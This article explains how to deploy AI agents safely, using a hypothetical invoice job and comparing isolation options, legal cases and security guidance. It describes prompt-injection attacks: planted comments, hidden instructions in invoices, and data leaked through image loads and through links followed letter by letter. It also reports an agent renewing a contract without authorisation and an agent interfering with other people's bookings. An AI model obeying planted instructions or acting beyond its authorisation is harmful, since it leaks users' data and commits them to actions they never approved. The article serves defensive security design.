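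The first four don't rely on the agent's model to recognise an attack, although a model may help choose the rules. Confirmation usually does. Operator normally asked before submitting a form, and Shapira and colleagues found it much harder to make the agent post a comment without asking. But when the user said they were going for coffee and told it to do the job "end-to-end", Operator treated the planted comment as part of the job and posted it. People are most likely to give such an instruction when they won't be there to notice a mistake.

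Shapira and colleagues reported their attacks to all four developers. Browser Use responded that protection needs several layers, such as lists of allowed sites and accounts with limited privileges. Limiting an account's privileges is useful because the website enforces the limits, whatever happens in the browser.

The right safeguard depends on whether the job needs an account. An agent can compare prices or read the news in a logged-out browser with almost no inconvenience to the user. For jobs that need an account, such as answering mail or ordering groceries, the best available choice is to log in to only the necessary site in a separate browser and restrict the agent to that site. An extension in the user's everyday browser is the most convenient option, but it gives the agent access to every account the user is logged in to.

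### Comet, Amazon and agents that look like their users

Websites may not be able to tell an agent from a customer. When the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shops on Amazon, the requests come from the customer's own browser and use the customer's login. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

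Shapira and colleagues propose a standard way for agents to identify themselves. A website could then check an agent's purchases more carefully or label its comments. But it could also block the agent, so a developer whose agent depends on sites that would block it has a reason not to adopt the standard.

Amazon has tried to keep Comet's agent out through the courts.

- In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity for covertly accessing customers' accounts. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected to agents because they don't look at advertising, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports.
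- On 9 March 2026, a federal court in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge considered Amazon's permission necessary even if the customer had agreed.
- On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
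- On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.
- On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports.

The appeals court concluded that it is the user who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the court reached this decision because, when someone uses Comet, their browser contacts Amazon and Perplexity's servers never do. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as technically correct.

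The court limited its decision to the facts before it, which involved only one kind of browser agent. With a remote browser, the developer's own machines contact the website, so the same reasoning might lead to a different answer. A remote browser keeps the agent away from the user's files, but it could also give the developer more legal responsibility.

As well as going to court, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its shop in September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use a password without seeing it, but that wouldn't limit what Muse could buy.

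Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping customers on its own pages, where it can show them personalised products. Its security concern is still reasonable, because an agent that follows planted text can place an order the customer never wanted, and Amazon may see only a normal purchase from a normal account.

The appeals court's answer may have a drawback for users, because if the user is the one who accesses the website, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms. When Amazon blocked Muse, it displayed a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent breaks its conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

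## The same job under each deployment, and how to choose

Alice runs a small design studio and wants an agent to take over a monthly chore. The agent has to collect last month's invoices from her email and from a supplier's website, enter them in a spreadsheet and send the spreadsheet to her accountant. Alice and her numbers are hypothetical.

- Her laptop account can open and change 60,000 files, 50 of them in an invoices folder.
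- Six of the other files hold keys for online services.
- Her mailbox contains 20,000 messages.
- Her browser is logged in to 25 websites, including her mail and the supplier's site.
- The laptop can contact any public internet address and five other machines in the studio.

Eight of the invoices arrive by email and four are on the supplier's site. So the agent has to read eight messages, use two logins, edit one existing file, contact two services and send one email, but it doesn't need any of the keys.

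### Counting the agent's access

To make the deployments comparable, Alice gives each agent enough access to do the whole job.

- In her own account, the agent has a shell and no sandbox, and it can start her browser.
- In the process sandbox, container and virtual machine, it has a connector to her mailbox and her password for the supplier's site. A filter blocks its commands from contacting any other site. The container and virtual machine share only the invoices folder.
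- With accounts of its own, it has a local account limited to the invoices folder, a mailbox to which Alice forwards invoices, and a supplier login that can only view them. A firewall limits it to those two services.
- On her desktop, it may use her mail program, browser and spreadsheet program.
- In a browser, it edits a copy of the spreadsheet that she has put online. One version uses her everyday browser. The other uses a separate browser that is logged in to the two necessary sites and can't open any others.

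| Deployment | Files it can open | Files it can change | Messages it can read | Logins it can use | Keys it can read | Sites it can contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Needed for the job* | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alice's account | 60,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 25 | 6 | Any |
| Process sandbox | 60,000 | 50 | 20,000 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Accounts of its own | 50 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Container | 50 | 50 | 20,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
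| Virtual machine | 50 | 50 | 20,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Live desktop | 60,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 25 | 6 | Any |
| Everyday browser | 1 | 1 | 20,000 | 25 | 0 | Any |
| Separate browser | 1 | 1 | 20,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The deployments narrow different parts of the agent's action set, I ∩ P ∩ B. Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines narrow the boundary (B), while separate accounts mainly narrow the permissions (P). A browser gives the agent a narrower interface (I) than a shell or a desktop does. In Alice's own account and on her live desktop, the interface is wide and there is almost no boundary, so the agent can do nearly everything she can.

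Seven of the eight agents can read all 20,000 messages, 2,500 times as many as the job needs. Moving the agent from the process sandbox to the virtual machine removes its access to 59,950 files but to no emails, because the mail service checks only the login. The container and virtual machine have identical rows because they give the agent the same access as long as their isolation holds. The virtual machine is harder to break out of, but the counts don't measure that.

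Limiting the agent to two sites also gives less protection than it seems to, because a mail service will deliver a message to anyone. The sandboxed agent could read one of Alice's keys and email it to a stranger through the connector, which runs outside the sandbox.

### The deployments compared

| Deployment | What it can read, change and send | In whose name | What survives the session | Typical failure | Safeguard that fits | What that leaves open |
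|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's account | Reads and changes all her files and accounts, and sends anywhere | Alice's | Changed files, and any start-up commands it added | It misuses a valid key or deletes unrelated files | Narrower keys, and backups it can't reach | Everything else she can do |
| Process sandbox | Reads all her files, changes one folder, and uses her mail | Alice's | Files in the folder | A trusted program outside the sandbox runs a file it wrote | Blocking reads of the home folder and writes to settings files | Her mailbox |
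| Accounts of its own | Reads forwarded invoices, changes one folder, and sends from its own address | The agent's | The accounts and their contents | Someone grants too many rights or forgets to remove them | Regular reviews of its rights | Leaks of the invoices themselves |
| Container | Reads and changes one folder, and uses her mail | Alice's, on outside services | The folder, and the container until she deletes it | An unsafe setting or a kernel flaw exposes the host | Prompt updates and few privileges | Her mailbox |
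| Virtual machine | Reads and changes one folder, and uses her mail | Alice's, on outside services | The folder, and the guest's disk until she deletes it | File sharing exposes more of the host than intended | Sharing a copy of the files | Her mailbox, with less monitoring |
| Live desktop | Reads, changes and sends whatever the approved programs can | Alice's | Changes in any of those programs | A click has an effect it didn't expect | A separate session with only the necessary programs | Any action in those programs |
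| Everyday browser | Reads and changes data in 25 accounts, and sends anywhere | Alice's | Changes on websites | Text on one site leads it to act on another | Limits on which sites it may read or change | Misuse of the permitted sites |
| Separate browser | Reads and changes data in two accounts, and uses her mail | Alice's | Changes on two sites, and any saved logins | Planted text in an email leads it to misuse the mailbox | Her approval before it sends anything | Deleted mail, and wrong figures |

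The email to the accountant survives the session in every case, and no deployment can recall it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Any agent that handles Alice's mail is exposed to an attack that doesn't require a flaw in the boundary. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
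- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

A mailbox can provide all three. It holds private messages, it lets the agent send new ones, and an attacker can put instructions in it by sending an email. For example, a stranger could send Alice a fake invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to forward her password-reset emails.

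Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in a session.

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs another reliable way to check them.

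Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state as well as sending messages. The rule therefore also covers planted text that leads the agent to delete Alice's mail or place an order with her supplier. But in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to a diagram that marked it as safe to combine untrusted input with the ability to change state. An agent without access to private data can still do harm, for example by posting abuse on a public website.

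The rule is meant to prevent the worst results of prompt injection, but Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter a new contract. No attacker is involved, so the agent needs a limit on what it may buy, and filtering out malicious emails wouldn't help.

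### What removing one condition costs

The job as Alice described it needs all three conditions, so the virtual machine has the same problem as her own account. She can change the job to remove or weaken one of those conditions.

| Version of the job | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out | Cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole job, using her mailbox | 20,000 messages | Yes | Yes | None |
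| The agent gets only forwarded invoices | The invoices and the spreadsheet | Yes | Yes | She has to maintain a forwarding rule, which may miss some invoices |
| The agent reads mail only from known suppliers | 20,000 messages | Less | Yes | She has to handle new suppliers herself |
| The agent prepares the email and Alice sends it | 20,000 messages | Yes | Only through the supplier's site | A few minutes a month |
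| Alice uploads the 12 invoices to an agent with no network | The invoices and the spreadsheet | Yes | No | She has to collect the invoices and send the result |

Limiting the agent to mail from known suppliers removes the second condition only if those suppliers are trustworthy and nobody has broken into their mailboxes. The agent's mail tool also has to enforce the limit, because an agent that can search the whole mailbox may open messages from strangers even if it has instructions to ignore them.

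Sending the email herself takes Alice little effort. The agent can still read everything it could before, but it can't mail anything out until she has looked at it. If she doesn't want to approve each message, she could give the agent a mail tool that can write only to her accountant, so an attacker would have to find another way to get the data.

In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison argues that the agent's way of sending data out is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove, but two cases he describes from 2026 show how easily a developer can miss such a route. In one, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let an agent send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain images stored on an attacker's server. When the user opened a message, the request for the image could carry private data to the attacker.

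The second case involved the web tool in Anthropic's Claude chat product. To stop the agent from putting private data into a web address, Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul, who found the flaw, built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet. The agent spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to the site's owner by following these links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

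OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a stricter ChatGPT setting that limits how data can leave, but also limits what ChatGPT can do. The setting replaces live browsing with stored pages and turns off agent mode. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change them, when these conflict with its protections. Alice would probably have to collect the invoices and send the email herself, leaving ChatGPT only the spreadsheet. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says most users don't need the setting.

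Planted text can still affect an agent that can't reach anything outside its environment. An invoice might contain hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details in the spreadsheet. If Alice and her accountant don't notice, the next payment could go to the attacker. Someone therefore has to check the spreadsheet against the original invoices before anyone relies on it.

#### Do better models make the rule unnecessary?

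Recent Claude models in auto mode resisted every attack in Trajectory Labs' tests, and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic then joked that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". If models can reliably resist planted instructions, Alice could safely use one agent that meets all three conditions, and removing a condition would only slow her down.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation. The attacks covered 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and the testers had optimised them against an older model. An attacker who writes to thousands of mailboxes can try many more variations and needs only a few to work. Better models justify worrying less about a low-value job. For Alice, the quickest precaution takes a few minutes a month, so she has little to gain by relying on the model alone.

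### What governments and industry advise

The six-agency guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate agrees on most practical measures with *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Both recommend minimum necessary access, several layers of defence, isolation, and human approval before actions that are hard to reverse. Alice would need to approve the email to her accountant under either document.

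The agencies and the Frontier Model Forum disagree more about which jobs to give an agent. The agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. The Forum tells deployers to weigh security against usability, and accepts that skilled, risk-tolerant users may use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work. Its members sell agents, so they have an interest in leaving that choice open, while the agencies don't bear the loss when organisations decide not to automate work.

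Neither document settles whether Alice's job is low-risk. The 12 invoices contain bank details, and her mailbox contains far more than invoices, even though the task sounds routine. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, which resembles a larger version of her job, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. Alice's agent would be much less dangerous if it couldn't pay anyone, so "handling invoices" is too vague a description for assessing the risk.

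The guidance also differs on identity. The six agencies want developers to give every agent its own identity and keys, while the Forum treats identity management as an open research question. The Forum suggests granting permissions only while a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring work. Alice could connect the mailbox once a month and disconnect it when the agent has finished. If the agent checked for invoices every hour, she would probably leave the mailbox connected.

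Both documents recommend isolation without ranking containers against virtual machines. They also leave operators to decide how much potential harm justifies asking a person for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate says that system designers or operators should make this decision, not the agent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. This makes the decision harder, because too many requests can be as unhelpful as too few.

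After an agent interfered with other customers' bookings at a gym, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended its advice to individuals. It recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, especially when the agent deals with outside services or other users. Alice's job involves a supplier and an accountant. Monitoring every step would take about as long as doing the job herself, so she would have to choose which steps to check.

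### Should isolation depend on the user's skill?

Anthropic advises developers to "match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight". By this rule, programmers can rely partly on approval prompts, but office workers need a firm boundary. Anthropic considers it a mistake both to burden experts with too much friction and to trust non-experts with decisions they can't assess.

The advice works well for people who can't judge the agent's actions. If Alice doesn't understand a command that deletes files, asking her to approve it transfers responsibility to her without making the command any safer.

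The evidence for giving experts less isolation is much weaker. Professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, although they presumably had the skill to recognise more of them. Anthropic also found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or turned off the permission prompt for a shell command. A user's skill is therefore weak evidence of how closely they will supervise an agent, even if it indicates how well they could. Skill also doesn't help when an agent acts too fast for anyone to intervene, as happened at PocketOS.

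How well a user can supervise an agent also depends on what the agent shows them. Alice may not understand the script that extracts amounts from invoices, but she can compare 12 rows in a spreadsheet with 12 invoices. She also knows her accountant's address and roughly what each supplier charges. She may check this result more reliably than a programmer checks a shell command after reviewing dozens of others that afternoon.

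Her ability to check the spreadsheet doesn't justify giving the agent access to her keys, because a leaked key wouldn't show up there. Anthropic's advice is therefore more useful as a minimum. Users who can't supervise a type of action need a firm limit on it, and experts often do too, especially if they have access to valuable systems. Anthropic doesn't follow its own advice consistently. Cowork is aimed at office workers, but it controls their desktop programs outside any sandbox.

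### The case against always choosing the strongest isolation

Alice's job shows why always choosing the strongest option may not work, even if a virtual machine isolates an agent better than a container and cutting off network access is safer than filtering it.

An agent in a virtual machine with no network, connectors or shared folders can't collect her invoices. She would have to supply them, and might, for example, export her whole mailbox to the virtual machine because that is quicker than finding eight messages. That would expose more than the original arrangement did, because the agent would have a permanent copy of all her mail, which she couldn't withdraw by revoking its login.

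Stronger isolation can also make problems harder to notice, as companies found when their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. This matters little to Alice, who probably has no security staff. A company that must detect data theft quickly might prefer a weaker container that it can monitor, at least until it has monitoring software inside its virtual machines.

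Users may also turn the protection off. In ChatGPT, a user on a personal account can disable Lockdown Mode for a single chat from a menu. If Alice does this every month because the agent can't open the supplier's site, the setting protects her other chats but not the one that handles her invoices. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of permission prompts, were bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic was promoting auto mode, but the bypass figures from its own users make this account plausible.

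These problems are good reasons to keep the access a job needs, but not to give the agent access to everything else. Alice's six keys don't help with her invoices, so she loses nothing by removing them. If a product already runs its code in a virtual machine, she also gains little by choosing one that doesn't.

### A choice for Alice

It makes sense to decide which accounts the agent will use before deciding where it will run, because the accounts determine what it can do on outside services.

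1. Alice creates a mailbox for the agent and forwards only invoices to it. If the supplier offers a login that can view invoices but not place orders, she gives the agent that. Otherwise she downloads the four invoices herself.
2. She limits outgoing mail to her accountant's address, or has the agent save a draft for her to send.
3. She runs the agent's code in a virtual machine and gives it a copy of the spreadsheet instead of the invoices folder. A container would do if the machine held nothing else of value.
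4. She allows network access only to the agent's mailbox and the supplier's site.
5. Before the spreadsheet goes to the accountant, she checks the amounts and bank details against the invoices.

The agent can then read eight messages, use two logins of its own, edit one file and contact two sites, which is what the job needs. An attacker could still send a fake invoice that passes the forwarding rule, but planted text could expose only the month's invoices and the spreadsheet, and only to the accountant or the supplier's site.

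Setting this up might take an hour or two, which is reasonable for a monthly job but not for one Alice will do only once. For a one-off job, she could use a separate browser logged in to her mail and the supplier's site, have the agent save a draft, and log out of both afterwards. The agent could read her whole mailbox while it worked, so she would accept more risk for a short time to avoid the setup.
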